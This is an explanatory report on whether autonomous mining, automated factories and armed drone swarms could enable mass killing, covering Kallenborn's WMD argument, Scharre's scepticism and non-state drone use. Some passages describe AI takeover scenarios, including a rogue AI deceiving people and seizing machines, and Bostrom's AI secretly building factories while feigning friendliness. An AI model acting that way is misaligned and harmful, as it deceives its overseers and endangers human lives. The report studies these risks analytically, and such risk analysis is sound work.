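# Autonomous Mining Machines, Automated Factories and Armed Drone Swarms as a Route to AI-Enabled Mass Harm

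## The machines, the kinds of harm and who might cause it

Autonomous mining machines, automated factories and armed drones developed separately. Mining companies run driverless trucks, some manufacturers run production lines with almost no one on the factory floor, and armies launch drones in very large numbers. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI could join extraction, manufacture and attack into one chain that needs very few people. Whoever controlled that chain could kill on a large scale or seize the resources that others live on.

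*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans, as an answer to people who hear such warnings and ask "But how?". One scenario closely matches the idea discussed here. In it, robotics companies own fleets that by 2029 do enough mining and manufacturing to sustain the production of more robots. The companies no longer depend on the outside economy or on their governments, and the companies and governments end up at war. Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility and do not call it inevitable. One company, looking for a way to end the conflict, uses its robots to equip a secret bioweapons programme. When a government then attacks a different robotics company, the company with the programme grows desperate and releases its pathogens, and most people die within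 months. The self-sustaining industry gives the company its independence and secrecy, but the deaths come from bioweapons, which people already feared.

### Weapons, swarms, factories and mines

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines it almost identically, as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons whose operator watches and can step in. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold it. Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on the subject, have agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous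 weapons, adding that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life.

The standard view covers too much, including landmines and missile interceptors that navies and armies have fielded for decades. Lundgren and Wood point out that even a chatbot running a propaganda campaign might qualify, since it picks out users and "engages" them. Narrower definitions exclude too much. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so demanding that the ministry could say Britain had no such weapons and planned none. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a definition that requires a machine to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so the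 definition would decide the debate over a ban in advance. They prefer a broad base definition, with further terms for each kind of system.

The broad definition is adequate for judging mass harm, but the label alone is a poor guide to how many people a weapon could kill. It covers both a buried landmine and a drone that hunts for people. The definition also excludes much that looks autonomous on video. Many drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target. If a person chose that target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

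"Swarm" is an even looser term. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI in uncrewed aircraft, describes a swarm as several aircraft working toward a shared objective, each adjusting to what the others do. Similarly, in this report a drone swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another toward a shared goal, while massed drones are many drones launched together that do not coordinate. Researchers disagree about the boundary. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes a light show in which some 400 drones form the picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call that a swarm because the coordination succeeded, while biologists and psychologists insist that it is not one because they care about the process that produced the picture. Under this report's definition, these are massed drones if each one only flies a track that a choreographer wrote beforehand.

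Massing drones requires the money and production capacity to build large numbers of them, whereas a swarm also needs software that keeps working when some of its drones fail. Neither term specifies who picks the target, or whether there is one. A swarm can be unarmed and used to survey farmland or search for survivors, and massed armed drones can each have a human pilot.

An automated factory runs production with few or no workers on the floor. An autonomous mining machine is a truck, drill or loader that extracts or moves ore without an operator on board. Mining here always means digging ore; explosive mines are covered with the weapons above. An automated factory, or a mine that uses these machines, can still be far from running by itself. A driverless truck may have a supervisor in a control room and a mechanic in the workshop, and a plant with an empty floor still has engineers and suppliers.

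### From materials to resupply

The chain in the opening claim has seven links. They run in the order below, with the last leading back to the first.

| Link | What happens there | Does a single attack need it? | Does a sustained campaign need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mining and refining of metals and other inputs | No, the attacker can rely on goods already made | Yes, once stocks run out |
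| Components | Production of parts such as motors, batteries and chips | Only as a purchase | Yes, in a steady flow |
| Assembly | Parts become working machines | Yes, unless the attacker buys or steals finished ones | Yes |
| Software | Programs for flight, coordination and choice of targets | Yes | Yes, with changes as defenders adapt |
| Deployment | The machines reach the place of attack | Yes | Yes, again and again |
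| Effect | The attack kills people or takes control of something | Yes | Yes |
| Resupply | New machines replace those lost or used up | No | Yes |

A single attack uses only the middle of the chain. The attacker need not own the mine that supplied the copper in the motors, or even know where it is, so automated mining is close to irrelevant. The attack's success depends on whether the attacker can get the machines, make them work and bring them past the target's defences. In a campaign that lasts months, defenders shoot machines down, batteries wear out, and the side that cannot replace its losses has to stop. Mines and factories therefore affect the outcome a great deal, as they did in the industrial wars of the twentieth century.

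Evidence about one end of the chain, from mine to drone, is therefore weak evidence about the other. A cheap drone that finds its own target does not show that anyone can build a million of them without workers, and a mine full of driverless trucks does not make a terrorist attack more likely.

Needing few people also matters because the workers at each link are a check as well as a source of labour. They can refuse an order, talk to a journalist, go on strike or lead the police to the operation. Automation that replaces them removes this check, even where it saves no money.

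### Two harms and three actors

In this report, mass harm means deaths in the thousands or more, or the forcible denial of essentials to a large population. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, and this one is well below those in the literature on global catastrophe. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) require at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. They chose one million as a middle figure, because an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković held that 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, but that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would.

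The answer depends on the threshold for harm. Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons did not look likely to cause a catastrophe of the size they were considering in the near term, given production capacity and costs. They thought the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was much more dangerous. They also expected military AI to raise difficult cases in which hundreds of thousands of people might die, but perhaps no more. Those cases would still far exceed the threshold for mass harm. Because their judgement rests on production capacity and costs, cheap automated manufacturing would do the most to weaken it.

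Whether an attack meets the threshold for mass harm depends on the harm it does, whatever the attackers intended. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*). It was a terrible crime, but it fell short of mass harm by the measure used here.

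The definition covers physical attack and control of resources. In the second kind of harm, someone uses machines to seize or hold the mines, farmland, water, power or ports that a population depends on, and shuts the population out. This can kill as many people as an attack, though more slowly, and it may begin without any wish to kill. In another of the scenarios by Critch and Tsimerman, nobody intends a massacre. Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland because they pay better, and people can no longer afford food. The machines use force only late in the scenario, to suppress those who rebel. Whether the earlier stage is "forcible denial" or just a very cruel market is debatable, so the boundary of this second harm is less clear than a count of the dead.

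Three kinds of actor could do either, and they start from different places.

A state already owns or commands every link of the chain, with people working at each. Automation would let it fight with fewer soldiers and fewer trading partners. Critch and Tsimerman treat the reduced need for trading partners as a danger in itself. They argue that as mining, manufacturing, farming and defence become automated, countries need one another less, diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and one country's preparations for war prompt others to prepare too. In their story, the states then program their "red lines" into drone fleets that respond at once to any breach, and the war escalates faster than leaders can call it off. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss autonomous weapons mainly as part of an AI race, in which competition pushes militaries toward systems they would not otherwise trust.

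A small group, such as a terrorist cell or a cult, owns almost none of the production chain, so it would have to buy or steal machines and do its harm in a single attack. AI might give such a group uplift (the difference between what an actor can do with AI and without it), mainly in software and assembly know-how.

An AI system acting against its operators' wishes is the most unusual of the three possible actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that lethal autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties through misuse by humans or by AIs acting without human involvement. A rogue AI would start with no body or property, but it could deceive people into working for it or take over machines they had built. It would have more machines to take over if software controlled mines, factories and weapons. It is also the only one of the three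 actors that might need the whole chain, from mines to weapons, to survive. A state depends on its workers and a terrorist cell depends on the society it attacks, but an AI that killed the people who run power stations would need machines to keep the stations running.

Companies don't fit this scheme well. Critch and Tsimerman put institutions in a separate category, between states and individuals. A firm that owned mines, factories and an armed fleet would in practice resemble a state more than a small group, though it would lack a state's legal standing.

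### From hidden factories to *Slaughterbots*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known early picture of an AI using factories and target-seeking machines against people. Bostrom imagines an AI far more capable than humanity that has secretly spread microscopic factories around the globe. At a set time, the factories all begin producing weapons, including mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets. The passage is only a few lines long, and Bostrom adds that such a capable machine could probably find a more effective method. The same chapter also describes harm through control of resources. An AI sure of its own safety might not attack people at all, and they would die instead because its building projects had covered the land they lived on.

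*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, divides the takeover into four steps. Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, the system comes to do most of that work, it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then it acts openly. The hidden factories belong to the third step and the robots to the fourth. The guide also reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis suggested that an AI might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

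Bostrom's scenario depends on manufacturing technology that nobody has. In it, all seven links of the chain fit inside a speck of dust, so the factories can be hidden. The newer versions use ordinary mines and plants instead. These are easier to believe in because such places already exist, but the scenario becomes harder to believe in another way because they are large, slow to build and visible from the air.

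Three years later, the short fictional film *Slaughterbots* brought the weapon to a mass audience, without the factories or the superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the film with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It shows a near future in which small armed drones have become cheap and common. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (CHAI, 2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, describes the danger shown as "targeted assassinations and terrorist attacks". *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) describes the launch in Geneva that November, where Russell presented the film to win support for a ban. The event took place during CCW talks attended by more than 70 countries. At the end of the film,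 Russell warns that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act.

In a statement to Gizmodo, Russell complained that ministers and military lawyers were still arguing over whether machines could be "truly autonomous" while "the technology for creating scalable weapons of mass destruction is moving ahead". "Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is a legal and political category that usually covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, though governments and scholars dispute its limits. By 2021, when a sequel came out, the original *Slaughterbots* film had over 70 million views, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). That figure measures how widely the fear had spread. A film with actors and special effects cannot show that such an attack would work, and this one assumes a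 supply of cheap drones.

More recent writing again connects the small drones of the film with the self-multiplying industry of the book. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists drone swarms beside new biological weapons among the destructive technologies that a burst of AI-driven progress could bring. There are three main views of where the danger lies. The first is that armed autonomous swarms are, or soon will be, weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch as many drones as they could afford. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* makes this claim about some classes of autonomous weapon. The second is that cost, production, reliability and defence will keep swarms a conventional threat, deadly in war but far less dangerous than nuclear or biological weapons. The third is that the weapons matter less than the prospect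 of an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. This could give overwhelming power to whoever controls it.

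## The view that armed autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell once said that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction (WMD) "because you can launch as many as you want". Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drones and WMD terrorism, asked whether that was correct in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. The study is probably still the most careful defence of the view, though its conclusion is narrower than Russell's. Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) are WMD, but that drone swarms as a class are not.

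Kallenborn uses "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon that picks its own targets and moves itself. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can pick targets, but it stays where soldiers put it, in a demilitarised zone with very few civilians. A similar turret on Antarctic sea ice would threaten almost nobody, but Kallenborn remarks that it could reach a research station if it had wheels.

### Two premises and what connects them

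Kallenborn first argues from scale that a swarm can pass any casualty threshold a definition might set, because its owner can always add more drones. The main limit is the software that coordinates them. In a shorter article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. This example is weaker than it looks because, as Kallenborn concedes in a note to the Air Force study, the thousand drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics display followed programmed paths and did not communicate, which makes them massed drones and not a swarm. Still, such displays show that one company can fly many small aircraft together, which is nearly enough to support the argument from scale.

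The other premise is that such a swarm cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Its software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, a soldier from an armed farmer, and a soldier who can still fight from one too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Smoke, shadow and rain make all of this harder. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* adds a danger specific to swarms, which is that one drone may mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and pass the mistake on to all the others.

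The two premises are connected because the swarms big enough to kill on a mass scale are also the ones most likely to choose their own targets. One person cannot supervise ten thousand drones, and one operator per drone would cancel the savings that make swarms attractive. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer and member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI at the time, goes further in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), arguing that a swarm of thousands is indiscriminate by nature because no operator could meaningfully control it. Kallenborn is more cautious and calls the emergence of such swarms "plausible". Governments have reasons to hold back, since a faulty swarm could kill their own troops or stray into a neutral country and bring it into the war.

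The two premises are not equally solid. The claim about scale is close to a truth of arithmetic, which is also its weakness. The number of deaths equals the number of drones launched, times the share that arrive, times the average number of people each arriving drone kills. More money buys more drones but does much less to raise the other two figures, and Kallenborn had almost no data on either. The closest case in the study is a January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria with about a dozen crude massed drones. Russia said the attack injured nobody.

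In 2020, Kallenborn limited the claim about discrimination to the near term, and thought that reliable discrimination might need near-human AI, which seemed "unlikely to be possible in the near future, if ever". The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued that machines might one day do better than soldiers, partly because a robot is expendable and can therefore hold its fire. AI has improved enormously since 2020, and the limits of that year's software are a poor basis for a permanent legal category.

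### Which definition of WMD?

Kallenborn draws on work by Seth Carus, who counted 20 definitions of WMD within the US government alone. They fall into two broad classes. Some list types of weapon, which makes them easy to apply but gives no guidance on whether a new weapon belongs on the list. Others cover anything able to kill very large numbers of people. These are too broad, because they include the airliners of September 11, 2001 and any chemical plant that terrorists might attack.

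A United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction from the 1940s lists the familiar ones and adds future weapons "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or to the others on the list. Carus treats it as authoritative. Kallenborn objects that the listed weapons differ too much to serve as a measure. Assassins have used toxins to kill one person at a time, so if a new weapon only had to match that, the definition would include handguns.

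Kallenborn therefore sets definitions aside and asks why governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from other weapons. He finds three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral objection that they kill civilians indiscriminately, and the unusual way they kill. Large enough swarms could do that much harm. The moral objection applies only to fully autonomous swarms, since a person who approves each target can spare civilians. Swarms with conventional arms do not kill in an unusual way. Their bullets and explosives leave no contagion or fallout, and defenders need no vaccines or protective suits.

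Meeting two of the three criteria is reasonable support for the label, though Kallenborn chose how to weight them. Whether swarms qualify depends largely on which existing WMD they are compared with. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War but only about 90,000 deaths, and they are firmly classed as WMD. Kallenborn puts swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological ones and possibly low-yield nuclear ones, and thinks them unlikely to match a bomb that destroys a city. Viveros Álvarez applies a much higher standard, drawing on judicial opinions that include a dissent at the International Court of Justice condemning nuclear weapons for their capacity to "kill millions" in a single use. No one has shown that a swarm could kill close to that many people.

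Kallenborn also asks how well swarms could do the jobs for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. The ratings are mixed.

| Role | Kallenborn's rating of swarms | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Killing large numbers | Potentially very effective, above all against civilians | Numbers can grow, and civilians have little or no protection |
| Deterring an enemy state | Poor beside nuclear weapons | Many kinds of defence exist, so the enemy may doubt the threat |
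| Assassination | Poor for most states | A swarm is noisy and easy to see, and fallen drones are evidence |
| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Depends on the setting | Power supply and weather limit how long drones can stay |

So swarms do best in the role that matters most for mass harm. Kallenborn worries particularly about genocidal regimes, because law and custom restrict the use of drones far less than the use of poison gas.

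### The argument that no new technology is needed

Felix Choussat (2026), who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, defends a similar conclusion with a different argument. The essay also appeared on a discussion forum as *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*.

Choussat argues that human pilots still fly most of the small drones that kill soldiers in Ukraine because combat requires so much judgement. A drone must spare its own side, see through camouflage and decoys, and deal with armoured vehicles. Nearly all of these requirements disappear if the aim is to kill civilians at random. Indiscriminate attacks therefore need less autonomy than ordinary combat and could become possible sooner.

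Choussat concludes that the remaining work is mostly combining existing technology, and that such weapons are held back by ethics and the lack of a military reason to build them, since an army usually wants a weapon that can tell friend from enemy. If that is right, the world is relying on governments' motives, which can change quickly. But Choussat reasons from parts that work separately and cites no demonstration of the whole system, and weapons programmes often run into trouble when the parts must work together.

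The point about indiscriminate attack strengthens the weaker half of Kallenborn's case. Kallenborn said that the machines could not discriminate, and Choussat adds that an attacker need not care whether they can. In reply to a reader on the forum, Choussat accepted that drones may eventually learn to distinguish targets, but expected drones without that ability always to be cheaper. If so, better AI would not remove the danger. The argument also depends less on swarming than its wording suggests. Drones that attack anyone they find need little coordination, so large numbers of autonomous drones might do much of the same harm without acting as a swarm.

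A nuclear programme needs materials and equipment that have few innocent uses, whereas the memory and processors in a drone are ordinary consumer goods. Choussat points out that sanctions failed to keep such parts out of Russia. A state that builds many drones can also say, perhaps truthfully, that they are for civilian use or conventional defence, so outsiders have no obvious point at which to object.

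The last step in the argument is that weaker states without nuclear weapons have the most to gain. Choussat expects the United States and China to have fully autonomous drones first, but both already have nuclear weapons, so the drones add only a little to their power. A weaker state without them gains much more, a way to threaten a superpower. Choussat considers chemical weapons a bad deterrent because they are hard to spread over a whole city and invite extreme retaliation. Biological weapons act slowly and may infect the country that released them. Drones could keep a city under siege, and Choussat expects the siege, with survivors cut off from food and medical care, to be worse than the first attack. Such an attack would cause mass harm both by killing people directly and by denying them essentials.

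Kallenborn rated swarms a poor deterrent because a threat works only if the enemy believes it, and defences give the enemy reason to doubt it. Choussat replies that defenders will struggle to cover a whole city, and most of the case for swarms as a deterrent for weaker states depends on that claim. But the risk of retaliation weakens that case. It is hard to see why a nuclear power would respond less harshly to the siege of a city than to a gas attack, and a weak state would have to consider that before making the threat.

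### What autonomy adds to rifles and artillery

One reader of the forum version asked what was new, since conventional weapons aimed at everyone can already destroy whole countries. Another observed that an attacker who wants to kill everyone in an area could use gas, disease or a siege. Both have a point. Conventional bombs burned Dresden and Tokyo. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people, many with machetes. The ability to add more units is not enough to make a weapon a WMD, because that is also true of rifles.

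The number of rifles that can be used at once, however, is limited by the number of people willing to fire them, and the Rwandan genocide needed a very large number of willing killers. Drones with human pilots have the same limit, since flying ten thousand FPV drones at once takes roughly ten thousand pilots. Autonomous drones still need people to build, store and launch them, but the number who must knowingly take part in the killing can stay small while the number of weapons grows. This is arguably the best argument for the view, though neither Kallenborn nor Choussat makes it their main one. It is strongest in the case of a regime that does not trust its soldiers to fire on a crowd.

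Swarms reduce the number of people needed for an attack only up to a point. In *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter, Kallenborn still calls swarms new weapons of mass destruction but adds that sustaining them requires a strong industrial base. For a state at war, much of the need for willing people moves from flying aircraft to building drones. A small group that buys finished drones for one attack doesn't need people to build them, but it still needs money and skill.

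Autonomy also keeps the attacker out of danger. States gain little from this because their artillery crews and bomber pilots can already kill from a distance. It matters more to a terrorist cell, which has no artillery and whose members may volunteer for a remote attack but not a suicide attack. Escaping blame afterwards is harder, because a swarm is conspicuous and leaves a lot of debris.

Cost per attack should also fall, because nobody has to train, pay or replace a pilot for each drone, but it is unclear by how much. The fictional manufacturer in the film *Slaughterbots* claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city, a figure invented for the script. The real cost depends on how many drones malfunction or are stopped by defenders, and the same uncertainty weakens the argument from scale.

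### What the label would change

If armed autonomous swarms count as WMD, the clearest legal effects would be in orbit and on the ocean floor. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states to station WMD there, and neither treaty defines the term, so both bans would cover swarms. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep WMD from terrorists, would matter more for preventing mass harm, but Kallenborn notes that it deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and might need an amendment to cover swarms.

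The main US criminal statute on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) carries penalties up to life imprisonment or death. It already covers ordinary bombs, which is why prosecutors could charge the Boston Marathon bomber under it. Classifying armed drone swarms as WMD would therefore change little in a US case against a terrorist with explosive drones.

Defenders of this view hope the label will have more political than legal effect. Viveros Álvarez thinks its stigma might deter states from using swarms and help build support for a ban. Kallenborn compares the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined, with the landmine treaty, which China, Russia and the United States have not joined. But the great powers may have accepted limits on chemical and biological weapons partly because those weapons were only modestly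 useful to them in battle. They want drones very much, and Kallenborn admits that success in banning autonomous weapons is likely to depend on the weapons' perceived military value.

The label might also make military intervention more likely. Critics say the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" frightens the public into wars, as many believe it did over Iraq in 2003. Kallenborn answers them with a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, and 63 percent did if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. The question named chemical weapons, so the phrase cannot explain the increase. But if people were reacting to the weapons themselves, calling a swarm a WMD, as Kallenborn proposes, may not move them in the same way.

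Classifying armed autonomous swarms as WMDs also requires a threshold. Kallenborn uses a thousand armed drones as a rough benchmark and suggests a "swarm score" based on numbers and munitions, but concedes that a treaty limit of 1,000 might simply lead to swarms of 999. Autonomy is even harder to check because it depends mainly on software. A fleet that counts as an ordinary weapon while a person approves its targets could become a WMD if a software update removed that approval.

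On December 15, 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a WMD, which shows how far the term can stretch. According to PolitiFact, John Caves of the National Defense University had been sceptical of the idea when the first Trump administration considered it in 2019. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* warns that the designation gives a basis for more military action abroad, and that a series of similar designations would dilute controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Swarms have a far better claim to the term than fentanyl because they are weapons. But each addition makes the next one easier to justify, and governments can use the term to excuse force as easily as to limit it.

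Most governments accept that the list of weapons of mass destruction may grow. In November 2026, 177 countries backed a resolution against new types of WMD in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the Belarusian foreign ministry in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. That support does not settle whether swarms belong on the list. Viveros Álvarez points out that customary law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, whether or not they are classed as WMD. A swarm that fits Kallenborn's description would be unlawful on that ground. The WMD label would therefore add most where existing law is weakest, in stopping states from building and stockpiling such swarms before anyone has used them.

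## The view that practical limits keep swarms a conventional threat

A weapon is classed as a WMD according to the harm a capable user could do with it, but the danger it poses also depends on who is likely to acquire it and make it work. Sceptics expect drone swarms to be deadly in war, much as artillery is, but doubt that the people most willing to massacre civilians could use a swarm to do it.

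### Buying drones is easier than using them together

*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) notes that anyone can order 50 drones online, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members to fly them. It cites an estimate by the researchers Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot's chance of completing a mission falls sharply beyond about four drones at once. A cell that wants to fly 50 therefore needs many more pilots, or software that lets the drones coordinate. A large, rich organisation might train the pilots, though even a dozen would be hard to direct. Coordinating software requires skills well beyond those needed for ordinary drones. States have flown large swarms, so terrorists are limited by their capabilities rather than by physics.

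Kallenborn and colleagues still warn that attacks with several drones could, at the extreme, cause mass casualties, and that current defences cope badly with more than one drone at a time. Because a massive attack is so difficult to mount, they want governments to plan for a wide range of attacks and to weigh the cost of defences against the risk to each target.

Kallenborn's work therefore supports both sides of the debate without contradiction. The 2020 study for the Air Force considers what a large autonomous swarm could do once somebody has one, while *Swarming Terror* considers whether terrorists could get one and use it. These are separate questions, since nuclear bombs are the clearest example of a WMD and no terrorist group has ever had one. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, Kallenborn (2024) is similarly cautious about governments, expecting some states to race for massive armed swarms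 and others never to develop sophisticated ones.

### Scharre's reply to *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons, made the best-known case against the film *Slaughterbots*. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in IEEE Spectrum the month after the film's release, he calls it effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban.

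Scharre concedes, in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), that hobby drones can become crude autonomous weapons and that nobody can keep the means to make them from would-be terrorists. But Scharre disputes four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

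Later events have weakened some of those judgements. Russia and Ukraine now build small armed drones by the million, though for use against each other's forces and mostly with human pilots. Outside suppliers continue to provide drones to both sides of Sudan's civil war, one of which is a paramilitary group. In October 2023 Hamas carried out a large coordinated attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, though gunmen did nearly all the killing. How well cities could defend themselves is still in dispute. But the film's scenario requires all four assumptions to hold at once for the same group, and nine years later no such group has appeared.

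Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually use real swarms. Scharre still thought these groups were unlikely to reach a scale at which their drones could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". According to the same IEEE Spectrum article, the two sides agree on what engineers can build but disagree about how governments and other institutions will react.

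Stuart Russell told the defence news site Breaking Defense that a prototype is already possible and that the barrier is mass production. He wants a treaty because, without one, companies could lawfully produce lethal swarms until they were as easy to get as assault rifles. Scharre told the same site that a growing threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. On Russell's account, too, a small group needs a larger producer, so the danger from terrorists would largely depend on what states and companies decide to make.

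### Limits that make one another worse

Terrorist groups are usually conservative about weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, explains that a failed operation can expose a network, destroy a safe haven and drive away supporters. Most groups are also short of money and have few elite engineers.

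In a large drone attack, these ordinary weaknesses aggravate one another. Many drones have to work together, and a group can only find out whether they will by testing them. Each test may attract a witness or an informer, so the group must choose between an unreliable weapon and a greater risk of arrest. A state doesn't face this choice, because it has test ranges and its engineers can run trials without risking arrest. More members would help a group with the work, but any of them might talk, and splitting into separate cells for protection makes coordination harder.

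Skill is also easy to lose. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State made its vehicle bombs more lethal through trial and error. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers were dead. Much of the engineers' knowledge came from practice, and the group could not replace it with a manual.

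Autonomy removes some of the practical difficulty. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* argues that secretive networks used to struggle to coordinate several pilots, and that one operator can now direct dozens of drones. This seriously weakens the argument that a swarm needs too many pilots. But someone still has to make the software work reliably, perhaps with help from AI, and the group still has to acquire, store and test the machines without being noticed.

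A group that could manage all this would also have to prefer it to the alternatives. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. Kallenborn and colleagues ask why terrorists would not just use a truck bomb, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995. The September 11 attackers killed nearly 3,000 people by combining two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Unlike truck bombs, drones might let attackers kill many chosen individuals and few bystanders, which Kallenborn and colleagues call "mass discriminatory terrorism". That would appeal more to a group with a list of enemies than to one that wants the highest possible death toll.

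### Five steps with invented numbers

Several moderate obstacles can together make success unlikely. Suppose a group has to do five things: hold together, obtain the machines, coordinate them, avoid detection and get past the target's defences. To use invented numbers, suppose also that each step has a 50 percent chance of success and that success at one does not change the odds at another. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

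Improving one step from 50 to 70 percent would raise the total from about 3 percent to about 4, while improving all five would multiply it more than fivefold. A tool that helps a little with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with a single step. General-purpose AI may be such a tool, because the same model can help with planning, logistics and software.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A disciplined group with money and good engineers will probably do well at most steps, and a chaotic one will probably do badly at most of them. If half of all groups have a 90 percent chance of success at each step and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the average at each step is still 50 percent. But about 30 percent of attempts now succeed, nearly ten times as many as multiplying the averages gives. Success at one step can also make success at another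 less likely. A group that hides well tests less, so its machines are less reliable, and multiplication then gives too high a figure.

The number of attempts also matters. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of success, there would be about a 46 percent chance of at least one in twenty succeeding. Nobody has measured these odds for real groups, so the sceptics can show that the obstacles compound to lower the chance of success, but not how low it is.

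### What non-state groups have done so far

Non-state groups have used armed drones in war for about a decade. A US commander described 12 small Islamic State drones overhead at once during the fighting for Mosul in 2016. On January 10, 2024, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, launched at least 18 one-way drones and three missiles at American ships, according to HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*. Analysts often cite these examples, which are not a full series but suggest that attacks have slowly grown in size. One of the deadliest attacks hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, and no group claimed responsibility.

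The number of attacks has grown much faster. In Colombia, the conflict monitor ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, The Guardian reported, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. A summary on ReliefWeb gives only 77 across both years, so the true number is uncertain, but ACLED and the ministry both show a steep rise. Most of the attacks targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups. In Africa, ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. One jihadist group, JNIM, used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in the Sahel over three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

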